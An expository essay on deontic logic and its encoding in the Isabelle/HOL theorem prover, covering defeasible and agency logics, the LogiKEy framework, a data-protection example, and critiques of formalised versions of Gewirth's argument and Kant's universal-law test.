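The cottage rules become harder near a cliff. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss a regulation, devised by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, that forbids fences but requires one where there is a cliff. A fence by the cliff breaks no rule, while a fence anywhere else does. Defeasible deontic logic, which Guido Governatori and others have developed for legal reasoning, represents this difference with priorities between rules:

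- **Rule 1:** a cottage ought to have no fence.
- **Rule 2:** a cottage near a cliff ought to have a fence.
- **Priority:** rule 2 is stronger than rule 1.

A rule's conclusion holds if the rule applies and every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion is overridden by a stronger rule. Inland, only rule 1 applies, so the cottage must not have a fence. Near a cliff, both rules apply and rule 2 overrides rule 1, so the cottage must have a fence. Rule 1 then has no effect, so the owner has violated nothing. Without the priority, neither conclusion would hold near the cliff, but there would still be no contradiction.

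Governatori and Antonino Rotolo handle breaches separately from exceptions, using chains such as "no fence, or failing that a white one". If an inland cottage has a fence, the ban still stands, the owner has broken it, and the duty to paint the fence white now applies. Pigozzi and van der Torre warn that many methods for handling exceptions lose the distinction between an exception and a breach. In those methods, once the fence exists, neither the ban nor its breach can be derived.

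In defeasible logic, new information can cancel a conclusion. A program can prove "the cottage must have no fence" until someone adds the fact that the cottage is by a cliff. Each proof therefore holds only for the facts entered so far, whereas in SDL a conclusion proved from a set of premises survives any addition to them. Someone also has to rank the rules that conflict, and some conflicting duties may have no ranking. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the resistance to the German occupation. A program can apply a ranking of these duties if someone supplies it, but cannot derive one from the rules.

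### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

Logics of agency add an operator for "Jane sees to it that", because "The candle ought to be out" does not specify who should put it out. With this operator, one can distinguish "Jane ought not to light the candle" from "Jane ought to see to it that the candle is not lit", which may require her to stop other people from lighting it.

In the version that Nuel Belnap and colleagues developed, time branches like a tree. Each complete path through the tree is a history, and a choice narrows the set of histories still possible. Jane sees to it that A if A holds in every history that her choice leaves possible.

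John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) argues against defining what someone ought to do as what it ought to be that they do. Suppose Jane has $5. If she gambles, she will end up with $10 or nothing, and if she refrains, she keeps her $5. In the best history, she gambles and ends up with $10. So it ought to be that she gambles, but it does not seem that she ought to gamble.

Horty therefore ranks actions instead of histories. In Pigozzi and van der Torre's summary, one action is better than another if all its possible results are at least as good as any result of the other, and the reverse is not true. Gambling can turn out better or worse than refraining, so neither action is better and Jane has no duty either way. But the ranking does not depend on probability, so Jane would still have no duty to gamble even if she had a 99% chance of winning.

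What an agent ought to do also depends on whether the model includes the agent's later choices. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. In Horty's version, accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth 0, and declining, so that someone less qualified reviews the book, is worth 5. If the model includes the professor's later choices, the best plan is to accept and write, so he ought to accept. If it covers only today's choice, accepting could lead to either 10 or 0, so he no longer has a duty to accept. Someone who knows that the professor never finishes anything may prefer the second model, but the logic doesn't determine which model to use.

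### Dilemmas and permissions

The logics also give different results for the man who has made two equally serious, incompatible promises. The table shows these results beside those for Jones, assuming that Jones is certain to stay at home but could still phone.

| Logic | Ought Jones to tell the neighbours? | Which promise binds the man? |
|---|---|---|
| SDL | Yes and no, a contradiction | Both, a contradiction |
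| Åqvist's F and G | Yes | They cannot both bind |
| Carmo and Jones | Ideally yes; actually both yes and no | Both, and anything possible becomes obligatory |
| Input/output, keeping what every consistent set of norms requires | No | Neither |
| Input/output, keeping what at least one consistent set requires | No | Each, but not the two together |
| Defeasible logic, with no priorities | No | Neither |

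The entry on promises for Carmo and Jones's logic depends on the same conditions as the derivation about Jones. Together, those conditions imply inheritance, so conflicting promises make anything possible obligatory, much as they do in SDL without axiom D.

A simpler way to tolerate dilemmas is to stop combining obligations altogether, but Horty has a counterexample to this too. Smith ought to fight in the army or do alternative national service, and he ought not to fight. Surely he ought to do the alternative service, but deriving that requires combining the two obligations. Both input/output methods in the table keep this conclusion because they separate norms only when the norms conflict, and Smith's two norms are consistent.

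SDL and the ranking logics treat whatever is not forbidden as permitted, so they cannot represent a question the law has not yet considered. Input/output logic distinguishes three kinds of permission.

- **Negative permission** covers whatever the rules do not forbid. Residents may park, because no rule forbids it.
- **Forward positive permission** covers what follows from an explicit permission. A guest may park on a Sunday, but residents have no permission of this kind.
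- **Backward positive permission** covers what the rule-maker cannot forbid without also forbidding something explicitly permitted. A ban on all parking would contradict the rule about guests, so the rule-maker cannot add one without changing that rule.

Makinson and van der Torre suggest that forward permission serves citizens who want to know what they may do, and backward permission serves legislators considering a new ban. A program that outputs "permitted" without specifying the kind of permission could mislead either group.

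### Checking norms without an agreed logic

The answers in the table differ even though a prover can confirm every step behind each of them. A user who dislikes a finding of inconsistency can therefore change the logic instead of the rules. Sometimes this is the right response, as it was when the data-protection rules were contradictory under SDL. But a user could also keep changing logics until an unwanted conflict disappears.

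Benzmüller and colleagues deliberately leave the logic open to revision, so a user who has trouble with an example can change the rules or the logic. That is sensible while the subject has no agreed standard, provided that whoever reports a verdict also reports which logic they used and why. Running the same rules through several logics also helps, because it shows which conclusions depend on the choice of logic. Even Jones's duty to go depends on it. The duty holds in Åqvist's systems whatever Jones does, but it no longer follows in input/output logic once his staying at home is entered as a fact.

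## How does a general theorem prover reason in a logic of obligation?

Benzmüller and colleagues use one prover, Isabelle/HOL, to run the same rules through several logics. They define each logic inside it, which takes less work than using a separate prover for each. Isabelle/HOL works in classical higher-order logic (HOL), which has no symbol for obligation, but users can define new symbols, and SDL's account of "obligatory" takes only one line to define. Logicians call this technique shallow embedding, which is unrelated to the numerical "embeddings" of machine learning.

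### Obligation as a definition

The sentence "the alarm is on" can be true in one world and false in another. HOL can represent it as a function, *alarm*, that takes a world and returns true or false. "alarm w" then means that the alarm is on in world w.

The Greek letter λ (lambda) is used to define new functions from existing ones. The expression λw. ¬(alarm w) stands for the function that takes a world w and returns true if the alarm is off there, so it represents the proposition that the alarm is off. Negation is also a function, which takes any proposition A and returns λw. ¬(A w).

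Obligation works in the same way. Let R w v mean that world v is acceptable from the standpoint of world w, and read ∀v as "for every v". Then:

O = λA. λw. ∀v. (R w v → A v)

Given a proposition A and a world w, this function returns true if A holds in every world acceptable from w, which is what "obligatory" means in SDL. Here is the whole of SDL in HOL. The words and letters on the left are from SDL, and the symbols on the right are mostly from HOL. The symbol ∃v means "there is a v".

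```
1  not A        :=  λw. ¬(A w)
2  A and B      :=  λw. (A w ∧ B w)
3  A or B       :=  λw. (A w ∨ B w)
4  A implies B  :=  λw. (A w → B w)
5  O A          :=  λw. ∀v. (R w v → A v)
6  P A          :=  not (O (not A))
7  valid A      :=  ∀w. A w
8  assumption:      ∀w. ∃v. R w v
```

The user also declares a type of worlds, the relation R and the basic propositions, such as *alarm*. Lines 1 to 7 only introduce names, so they cannot cause a contradiction. Line 8 is seriality, the condition that every world has at least one world acceptable relative to it.

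Axiom K and necessitation are not on the list because they follow from the definitions. Necessitation, for example, follows because a proposition that holds in every world also holds in every acceptable one.

A user can easily make the mistake of entering a fact of a case, such as "the back door is open", as valid. This states that the door is open in every world, so a prover can derive by necessitation that it ought to be open. The encodings by Benzmüller and colleagues therefore also include truth at one named actual world, which suits the facts of a case.

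### One formula, step by step

Axiom D states that if A is obligatory, not-A is not. To prove it, Isabelle replaces each SDL symbol by its definition:

1. The claim is: valid (O A implies not (O (not A))).
2. Replacing "valid", "implies" and the outer "not" gives ∀w. ((O A) w → ¬(O (not A)) w).
3. Replacing O and the inner "not" gives ∀w. ((∀v. (R w v → A v)) → ¬(∀v. (R w v → ¬(A v)))).

The last line contains no deontic symbols, so any HOL prover can work on it. The proof is the usual one for D. Line 8 guarantees that an acceptable world exists, and A and not-A cannot both hold there.

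If the user deletes line 8, the proof fails, and a model with a single world from which no world is acceptable is a counterexample. Conversely, line 8 follows if D is valid for every proposition A. Let A be a proposition that is true in every world. Then A is obligatory at any world w, so by D its negation is not obligatory at w. The negation must therefore be false in some world acceptable from w, so such a world exists. Axiom D and line 8 are therefore equivalent, and a user can switch between logics by changing one line.

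### What higher-order logic adds

The last argument is about SDL rather than within it, because it quantifies over all propositions. Propositions are functions, and first-order logic quantifies only over individuals, so it cannot express the argument directly. In HOL, the same tools can be used to reason in a logic and to prove facts about it. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, use them to prove that the principle "whatever is necessary is true" holds exactly when R relates every world to itself. The principle is suitable when R is used to interpret necessity, but not when it is used to interpret obligation.

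Legal rules also contain phrases such as "every customer" and "all personal data". The embedding handles these by defining "for all x, A x" as λw. ∀x. (A x w). The English wording leaves open whether x ranges over everything that could exist or only over what exists in the world w, so the user has to decide this in the definition.

Since every embedded logic is a set of definitions in one language, a user can combine operators from several logics. The encoding of Alan Gewirth's ethical theory, for example, uses operators for necessity and possibility alongside those for obligation. Replacing one logic by another also takes little work. For Åqvist's system E, write v ≽ y for "v is at least as good as y". The conditional obligation "given A, B is obligatory" then becomes:

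O(B/A) := λw. ∀v. ((A v ∧ ∀y. (A y → v ≽ y)) → B v)

In system E, "B is obligatory given A" is true if B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. The complete encoding of system E in the theorem prover Isabelle takes about 30 lines of code. Using this encoding, Isabelle proved that the principle that distinguishes system G holds whenever the ranking of worlds is transitive.

### Faithful embeddings

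A prover cannot detect a mistake in these definitions. If line 5 began with "there is an acceptable world" instead of "for every acceptable world", the proofs would still be correct, but they would be about permission rather than obligation. Researchers therefore prove that an embedding is faithful, or, as *Monadic Second-Order Logic in HOL* (2026) puts it, that it "neither loses nor invents theorems". An embedding is faithful if a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL.

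For the Carmo and Jones logic, Benzmüller and colleagues proved this by hand in 2018. Their embedding has three basic symbols besides the propositions: one for the actual versions of a world, one for its potential versions, and *ob*, which lists what is obligatory in each context. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any Carmo and Jones model and build a HOL model with the same worlds, in which the three symbols behave in the same way.
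2. Check that the conditions on the three symbols, written as HOL formulas, hold in the new model.
3. Show that every formula is true at a world of the first model exactly when its translation is true at that world in the second. The argument starts with basic propositions and works up through "not", "or" and each kind of obligation.
4. Use this match to turn a countermodel in either logic into a countermodel in the other.

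"Valid in HOL" here means true in all Henkin models, a wider class than the standard models of higher-order logic. Henkin models have complete proof systems, but Gödel's incompleteness results rule out one for the standard models. The theorem therefore guarantees that every valid formula of the Carmo and Jones logic has a proof in HOL, although a prover may fail to find it. It doesn't show that the logic is a good account of obligation. A faithful embedding also reproduces a logic's faults, such as the derivation that Jones ought to announce his visit even though he stays at home.

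Proofs written by hand also contain slips. In the 2018 preprint, the case for conditional obligation reverses the two arguments of *ob* in two places. Correcting the order repairs the proof, so the theorem stands, but a proof checker would catch this kind of error.

Benzmüller (2025) used Isabelle to check faithfulness in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*. A shallow embedding is not enough for this because it turns O A into a function that keeps no record of the symbols used to write it, so nobody can state a theorem about all formulas of the logic. A deep embedding represents each formula as data that records its structure, and a separate function computes whether the formula is true at a given world. Benzmüller compared a deep embedding with two shallow ones. The minimal version passes only worlds through its definitions, as in the eight lines above. The maximal version also passes the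 set of worlds, the relation R and the truth values of the basic propositions. Isabelle proved automatically, by induction on the structure of formulas, that all three embeddings agree.

He then tested how well the tools worked with each version:

| Embedding | Proofs found for 38 true statements | Counterexamples found for 5 false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal shallow | 36 | 5 |
| Maximal shallow | 34 | 4 |
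| Deep | 33 | 5 |

The minimal version did best, as expected from its shorter formulas, but the difference was only three proofs, and Benzmüller does not treat it as conclusive. The logic was also plain propositional modal logic, without seriality or conditional obligations. He suggests the technique could replace hand-written faithfulness proofs for other logics.

Two extensions followed in 2026. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) adds quantifiers over individuals, which legal rules need. The main difficulty was that a formal language has only countably many variables, while a model can contain uncountably many individuals, so some individuals may have no variable to stand for them. Benzmüller and Kirchner solved this by having Isabelle check a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which states that every such model contains a countable part that satisfies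 the same formulas. *Monadic Second-Order Logic in HOL* adds quantifiers over sets.

### The undecidability objection

Propositional SDL and system E are decidable. HOL is not, since no procedure can always determine whether a formula of HOL is valid. Translating a question from a decidable logic into an undecidable one therefore seems unwise.

Benzmüller and colleagues reply that the embedding translates decidable questions into decidable parts of HOL. For example, "valid (O (A and B))" becomes ∀w. ∀v. (¬(R w v) ∨ (A v ∧ B v)). This formula belongs to the guarded fragment, a decidable part of first-order logic in which a relation such as R restricts the quantifiers. Isabelle's external provers pass such problems to solvers designed for them, so the user loses little by working in HOL.

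I think this reply succeeds for propositional rules. It covers less when rules quantify over people and data, and the case for HOL then rests mainly on experience. Most of that experience is encouraging, but the model finder Nitpick was no help with Paul Meder's encoding of a logic of agency and time, because Nitpick searches for finite models and that logic has only infinite ones.

A more expressive logic can also make proofs easier to find. George Boolos devised a valid argument with five premises whose shortest proof, in the kind of first-order system that automatic provers rely on, has more steps than anyone could physically write down. Benzmüller and colleagues report that when a person supplies one higher-order definition, provers find the rest of a short proof in milliseconds.

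### LogiKEy

LogiKEy, short for "Logic and Knowledge Engineering", is the framework that Benzmüller and colleagues built on these embeddings. It has three layers, with HOL underneath:

- **Logic:** definitions of an obligation operator and any others the user needs.
- **Ethical or legal theory:** the rules, written in that logic.
- **Application:** a program that uses the rules, such as a smart home that checks its handling of personal data.

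To build the logic layer, the user chooses a logic and a semantics for it, then encodes the semantics in HOL. The user then checks that the definitions are consistent, derives the logic's known axioms from them, proves faithfulness and tests standard puzzles such as Chisholm's. Puzzles and benchmarks are still necessary after a faithfulness proof, because a proof on paper does not rule out a typo in the code.

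In the theory layer, the user decides how much detail the rules need and lists their basic notions, quantifiers and words such as "must" and "may". The user then writes the formulas, checking for contradictions along the way, and compares what follows from them with what the rules ought to imply. If the results look wrong, the user can revise the formulas, the reading of a vague term or the logic itself. In the application layer, a separate component tests an AI system's proposed actions against the rules before the system carries them out.

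Most of this checking uses two commands, Sledgehammer and Nitpick. Sledgehammer sends a statement to several outside provers and, when one succeeds, suggests a short Isabelle proof that names the premises used. Nitpick returns a model or counterexample as a list of worlds and truth values, which a separate visualiser can draw as a diagram. Benzmüller and colleagues used these tools to check the four SDL translations of Chisholm's sentences and got the same results as they would by hand.

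One objection is that a framework that interprets every logic in classical HOL cannot be neutral between logics. Benzmüller and colleagues answer that they chose HOL for its expressive power and its tools, not as the one true logic, and that the logic built on top of it remains open to revision. This seems right for disputes about obligation, which concern the logic built on top. It is less reassuring for someone who rejects a principle of classical logic, because in Isabelle/HOL the proofs about a logic rely on classical principles.

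The method does not depend on Isabelle in principle, and *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) already uses LogiKEy's logics as interchangeable modules for checking the reasoning of language models. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) tested how well the method works in another proof assistant by moving 30 Isabelle files on Gödel's argument for the existence of God, which use an embedded modal logic, to Lean. A comparison program found all 548 pairs of statements identical. Lean's core has no equivalent of Sledgehammer or Nitpick, so Benzmüller wrote the proofs by hand, which lengthened them from 212 lines to 497, and recorded Nitpick's old results as comments. The embedding therefore works in Lean, but a user exploring an unfamiliar set of rules there would have to add other tools or do without quick answers.

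### The data-protection example

The contradiction that produced a duty to kill Mary came from four statements:

1. Personal data must be processed lawfully, for example with the person's consent (Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation).
2. If data have been processed unlawfully, the company must erase them without delay (Article 17).
3. If data are processed lawfully, the company must keep them. This rule comes from a contract with the customer, not from the regulation.
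4. The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

Benzmüller and colleagues also stated that the regulation protects data belonging to Europeans and that Peter is European. In SDL, the formulas for Peter's data are:

- protected implies O lawful
- (protected and not lawful) implies O erase
- O ((protected and lawful) implies not erase)
- not lawful, at the actual world

In the encoding, Peter's data is protected in every world. By the first formula, processing is lawful in every acceptable world, so by the third, the company keeps the data in all of them. The fourth formula activates the second, so the company also erases the data in every acceptable world. No world can satisfy both requirements, so no world is acceptable, which contradicts seriality.

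Sledgehammer's lists of premises match these steps. The proof of the duty to erase uses statements 2 and 4, and the proof of the duty to keep uses statements 1 and 3. The proof of the contradiction uses all four together with axiom D. But the proof that someone ought to kill Mary does not use D. If no world is acceptable, Mary's death occurs in all the acceptable worlds, because there are none. Giving up D would therefore remove the contradiction but leave the duty to kill her.

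In system E, the three rules become conditional obligations: O(lawful/protected), O(erase/protected and not lawful) and O(not erase/protected and lawful). A ranking like the one for Jones satisfies them. Worlds in which the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them are best, worlds in which it processes them unlawfully and erases them come second, and all others come last. Nitpick found a model, which shows that the rules are consistent. It also found a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary. The provers timed out while searching for a contradiction.

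System E proves that the company ought not to erase Peter's data, even though the company processed them unlawfully and the law therefore requires it to erase them. The published test of system E did not include this query. An unconditional obligation in system E describes the best worlds overall, and in those worlds the company has processed the data lawfully and therefore keeps them. This is deontic detachment, the same step by which Jones ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming. To advise the company correctly, a program has to check what is obligatory given that the processing was unlawful.

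In the 2018 version of the example, Benzmüller and Parent asked the plain questions in the Carmo and Jones logic, and only the duty to erase followed. Nitpick found counterexamples to the duty to keep the data and to the duty to kill the company's boss, who had Mary's role in that version. These are the answers one would want, but they depend on which worlds the model finder was free to leave out. Suppose we add two harmless premises about what is possible: the company could process the data lawfully and keep them, and it could keep the data while someone kills the boss. In this logic, obligations that can be met together combine into one, and an obligation extends to whatever it implies. The derivation is then:

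1. The company ought to process the data lawfully, and it ought to be that lawfully processed data are kept. Both can be met together, so the company ought to keep the data.
2. The processing was unlawful, so the company ought to erase the data. It follows that the company ought to erase the data or someone ought to kill the boss, in the sense of O(erase or kill).
3. The obligations in steps 1 and 2, to keep the data and to bring about "erase or kill", can be met together, but only if someone kills the boss. So someone ought to kill the boss.

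Nitpick's counterexample to an obligation to kill the boss was correct, but it must have lacked at least one of the two worlds that the new premises require. The 2018 statements covered what the company must do and had done, but not what it could do. A test for unwanted obligations should therefore include the options open in the real case. Otherwise, the model finder can leave them out and find a counterexample to an obligation that would follow if they were included.

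## What did provers find when ethical theories were encoded?

Researchers have encoded several ethical theories, including Alan Gewirth's argument for human rights, Immanuel Kant's universal-law test and the doctrine of double effect, which covers harmful side effects. Using theorem provers, they found an inconsistency in one version of Kant's test and showed that Gewirth's argument needs extra premises. But the prover Isabelle also accepted proofs that reach the expected verdict without using a theory's central idea.

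### Gewirth's argument for rights

Gewirth (1912–2004) was an American philosopher who argued that anyone who acts at all must accept, on pain of contradiction, that every agent has rights to freedom and well-being. Freedom means control over one's own behaviour through unforced choice. Well-being covers whatever a person needs to act successfully, from life and health to education. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains the argument from a single agent's point of view. In outline:

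1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense of worth achieving. Even a burglar does this.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent, so every agent has it.

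For Gewirth, the right in step 5 is prudential, because it protects only my own interests. It becomes a moral right in step 6.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked Alan Gewirth's argument in Isabelle in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018) and described the encoding in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019). They wanted to test whether the argument is valid, not to defend it. They used Carmo and Jones's logic and added a device from David Kaplan's work on words such as "I" and "here". Each sentence is true or false relative to a context, made up of a speaker and a world. A sentence is a priori if it is true in every context, as "I am the speaker" is.

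The encoding has these premises:

| Premise | Origin |
|---|---|
| Anyone who acts for a purpose regards it as good. | Gewirth |
| Anyone who regards a purpose as good also regards as good whatever they need for it. | Gewirth |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. | Gewirth |
| Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and could lack them. | Added to suit the logic |
| Anyone who is an agent is an agent a priori. | Added |
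| If something is possible then, given that a person a priori regards it as good, it is obligatory. | Added |
| If something is obligatory, it is also obligatory that it be possible. | Added, but close to Gewirth's wording |
| Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it is not actually possible. | Added |

A person has a right to something, by definition, if it is obligatory that nobody interferes with it.

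Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the second-to-last premise "ought implies *ought to* can". The ordinary principle, "ought implies can", is already a theorem of the logic, but it shows only that an agent could have freedom and well-being. The amended version makes it obligatory that the agent can have them, and the last premise, about interference, turns this into a duty not to interfere. That premise is too strong, because it implies that if a drought makes someone's well-being impossible, some person has interfered.

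Nitpick found a model of all the premises with one context, one individual and two worlds. The model needs two worlds because the individual must have freedom and well-being in one and lack them in the other. It proves that the premises are consistent, but it is a weak test of a theory about how people should treat each other, because the only person who could violate the right is the person who holds it.

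### A proof that does not need an agent

Isabelle verifies the whole proof in under a second. In the commented proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the added premise about goodness as the weakest they could find. It is in fact very strong, as a short derivation shows:

1. I could have freedom and well-being.
2. So, by the added premise, my having them is obligatory in the set of worlds where it is a priori that I regard them as good.
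3. Whether something is a priori does not vary from world to world, so this set contains either every world or none.
4. In Carmo and Jones's logic, nothing is obligatory in an empty set of worlds. The set therefore contains every world, and it is a priori that I regard freedom and well-being as good.

This derivation does not use the premise that I act for a purpose. The published proof reaches the conclusion in the same way. It derives the first two steps of Gewirth's argument, but no later line uses them. The conclusion therefore holds for every individual in the model, even one who never acts.

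The same reasoning applies to anything else that is possible, including lacking freedom and well-being. Lacking them is therefore also obligatory, and everyone has a right to lack them. The consistency check did not reveal the problem because Carmo and Jones's logic allows conflicting obligations. SDL would have produced a contradiction. A direct query would also have revealed the problem, because Nitpick could not have found a counterexample to the claim that people ought to lack freedom and well-being.

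Moving goodness into the "if" part repairs the argument: if something is possible and a person a priori regards it as good, it is obligatory. The proof then depends on there being an agent. Since I am an agent a priori, I act for some purpose in every context, so in every context I regard freedom and well-being as good. The rest of the published proof then works. The repaired premises also have a two-world model in which freedom and well-being are obligatory and lacking them is not. Gewirth's conclusion therefore follows from premises close to his own.

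### Do the added premises carry the moral weight?

Even after the repair, one premise is that whatever an agent necessarily regards as good is obligatory. This is the move from step 4 to step 5, which critics of Gewirth reject. Gewirth defended it with a proof by contradiction, which Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2019) reconstructs. If other people have no duty to leave me my freedom and well-being, then they may take them away, so it is permissible that I lack them. This contradicts my earlier acceptance that I must have them.

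The objection is that "must" changes meaning. A chess player who must keep her queen to win does not think that her opponent has a duty to leave it on the board. In the same way, I can consistently hold that I need my freedom and that nobody owes it to me. In *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, Bauhn (2024) presents Gewirth's answer that a person can give up the objects of particular desires, but not freedom and well-being. The chess player can leave the game, but nobody can act without being an agent. This makes the need inescapable, but it does not explain why the need gives other people a duty.

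The encoding hides this gap. Comments in the proof file describe the obligation that comes from goodness as "instrumental", meaning that it serves the agent's own ends. Yet the same function, *ob*, determines both this obligation and other people's duties, so an agent's need becomes a duty for others without any further step. Using one function for both also makes Gewirth's step from a prudential right to a moral one trivial, although that step has drawn much of the criticism.

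Bauhn discusses a different objection, from Bernard Williams and Virginia Held, that real people have particular aims and nobody is only a rational agent. Bauhn replies that a prudent person knows her purposes may change, so she wants to protect whatever she would need for any purpose. That is a good reason to value freedom and well-being in general, which supports Gewirth's third premise but not the disputed one about obligation.

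Gewirth's defenders deny that the critics have found a fault. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* argues that many critics, including Williams and Alasdair MacIntyre, misrepresented the argument. Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending Gewirth, acknowledges "widespread scepticism" in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2011). Isabelle cannot settle this dispute, but the encoding narrows it to a single line that a critic can reject.

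The formal theorem also goes further than Gewirth did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he strictly proved only that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have these rights. The theorem, which has no operator for what an agent must hold, states that agents have the rights.

### Kant's test as an axiom

Kant's Formula of Universal Law requires people to act only on principles that they could also will as universal laws. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added this formula to the Isabelle encoding of Carmo and Jones's logic in about 100 lines. She followed the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading, on which a principle fails if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone adopted it. For example, if everyone who needed cash made false promises to repay loans, lenders would stop lending, so the false promises would no longer bring in money.

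Kant called a person's principle of action a maxim. Singh represents a maxim as a triple of circumstances, act and goal, such as "when I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". The test has four parts:

- A person **wills** a maxim if, in every world where the circumstances hold, that person performs the act.
- A maxim is **effective** if the goal comes about exactly when the person wills the maxim.
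- A maxim is **not universalizable** if it is not effective when everyone wills it.
- The **universal-law axiom** states that a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalizable.

Singh added the word "well-formed" after discovering that the axiom is inconsistent without it. A maxim is ill-formed if its circumstances already contain the act or the goal, as in "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". A variation on her example, "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to square the circle", shows how a contradiction can arise. I can never reach the goal, so the maxim fails the test. If a prohibition is a duty not to perform the act in the circumstances, I have a duty, given that I am eating breakfast, not to eat it. This contradicts Carmo and Jones's logic, which rules out duties that nobody could fulfil.

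Singh regards this as a philosophical finding, because a principle of the form "do X when doing X" cannot guide anyone. Kant scholars had not discussed the restriction. With the restriction in place, Nitpick found a model.

### Lies, jokes and the murderer at the door

Singh then applied the axiom to two cases that Korsgaard had discussed. The first is the difference between lies and jokes. Both involve saying something false, but a lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, while a joke only has to amuse. Singh assumed as fact that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. Universal lying would then defeat the liar's goal, but jokes could still amuse people if everyone told them.

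In the second case, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Critics of Kant object that his test forbids lying even here, because murderers would stop believing the answers if everyone lied to them. Korsgaard replies that the murderer conceals who he is and what he plans, so the maxim is really one of lying to a liar. She does not extend this to a murderer who announces his intentions. Singh encodes three assumptions from Korsgaard's argument:

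- The murderer will believe that the victim is out.
- People do not believe a statement if they think the speaker is lying.
- If everyone acts on a maxim, everyone believes that everyone else acts on it. Singh calls this the heaviest assumption of the three.

Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited, that joking is permissible and that lying to the murderer is permissible. However, the printed proof about lying cites only the form of the maxim and the facts that it is well-formed and that its circumstances hold. It does not cite the definition of a lie or the assumption about trust. Singh notes that the proof about the murderer does not use the common-sense assumptions either. She explains that they are too weak to produce a prohibition.

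The cause is the formula for "well-formed". It requires that, in every world, both "if the circumstances hold, the goal is reached" and "if the circumstances hold, the person acts" are false. In propositional logic, an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So in every world, a well-formed maxim's circumstances hold, its goal is not reached, and the person does not act. Singh prints a maxim produced by Nitpick that has exactly this form.

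It follows that there is no world where everyone acts on a well-formed maxim. The claim "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" is then vacuously true, because its first part is false. Every well-formed maxim therefore fails the test, and the proof against lying would also work against telling the truth.

The axiom also prohibits any well-formed maxim of joking, but Isabelle proved that joking is permissible. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the assumptions of the joking proof must contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. The same is true of the murderer proof.

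Singh's definition is easy to correct. It should require only that the circumstances guarantee neither the act nor the goal, meaning that they hold in some world without the act and in some world without the goal. The intended argument against lying then works, because if everyone lies, nobody believes the lie and the liar's goal fails. The two permissions do not follow in the same way, because the axiom gives a condition for a maxim to be prohibited but none for it to be permissible.

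Singh also compared her system with Carmo and Jones's logic on its own and with a formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976. Her eight tests, drawn from moral intuition and writing on Kant, include whether obligations can conflict, whether the same obligations apply to everyone, and whether the system can prohibit both violence and conventional acts such as false promising.

| System | Tests passed |
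|---|---|
| Carmo and Jones's logic alone | 0 of 8 |
| Kroy | 2 of 8 |
| Singh | 8 of 8 |

Singh checked her system against these tests while developing it, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. None of the eight tests checks whether the system classifies a harmless maxim as permissible. Using Nitpick to search for a model of the assumptions about joking would have been a better test, because it could not have found one.

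### Tailoring a maxim

Even a correct encoding of Kant's test would face the tailoring objection that people can word a maxim so that it passes. Singh's example is "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". If only people called John Doe lied, most people would still trust what they were told, so the lies would still work. The maxim passes the test, but it is no better than an ordinary maxim of lying for money.

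Dismissing a person's name as morally irrelevant requires someone to decide which circumstances are relevant, and the test was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. Singh accepts this as a limitation of her system.

The wording can also make an innocent maxim fail. Suppose a man plans to marry another man so that they can share their lives. Critics of Kant worry that the man's maxim fails if its circumstance is "when I am a man", because sexual reproduction would end if every man adopted it. Kantians often reply that the correct circumstance is "when I love a man", and with that wording the maxim passes. Singh points out that choosing this wording requires knowing that people generally marry for love. A prover would certify either verdict, depending on which wording the user entered.

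Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to avoid tailoring by leaving circumstances out. A maxim in his logic contains only an act and a purpose, and a fixed rule replaces the names in it with variables. Karli's maxim "I will make Jan a false promise to get money for travel" becomes the law "everyone who wants money for travel makes someone a false promise". Karli has to will this law and her own maxim together, and the maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows. Olson wrote his three proofs by hand. They need these background facts:

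| Maxim | Background facts |
|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get travel money | Someone else wants travel money. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. People believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. |
| Murder a rival candidate to get a secure job | The murder secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer. Someone else wants to be hired over Karli. |
| Never help anyone, to have more leisure | Everyone wants leisure. Nobody can live without help from someone else. |

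The third proof also relies on the principle that a person must be alive to will anything. If nobody helps anyone, Karli dies, so she wills a world in which she is both alive and dead.

The background facts about promising are too strong. If people believe promises only when nobody makes false ones, Karli's own false promise is enough to destroy all trust. Her plan therefore contradicts those facts even without supposing that everyone does the same, so this proof does not need Kant's universal law, although the other two do. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that his logic cannot express "few" or "most".

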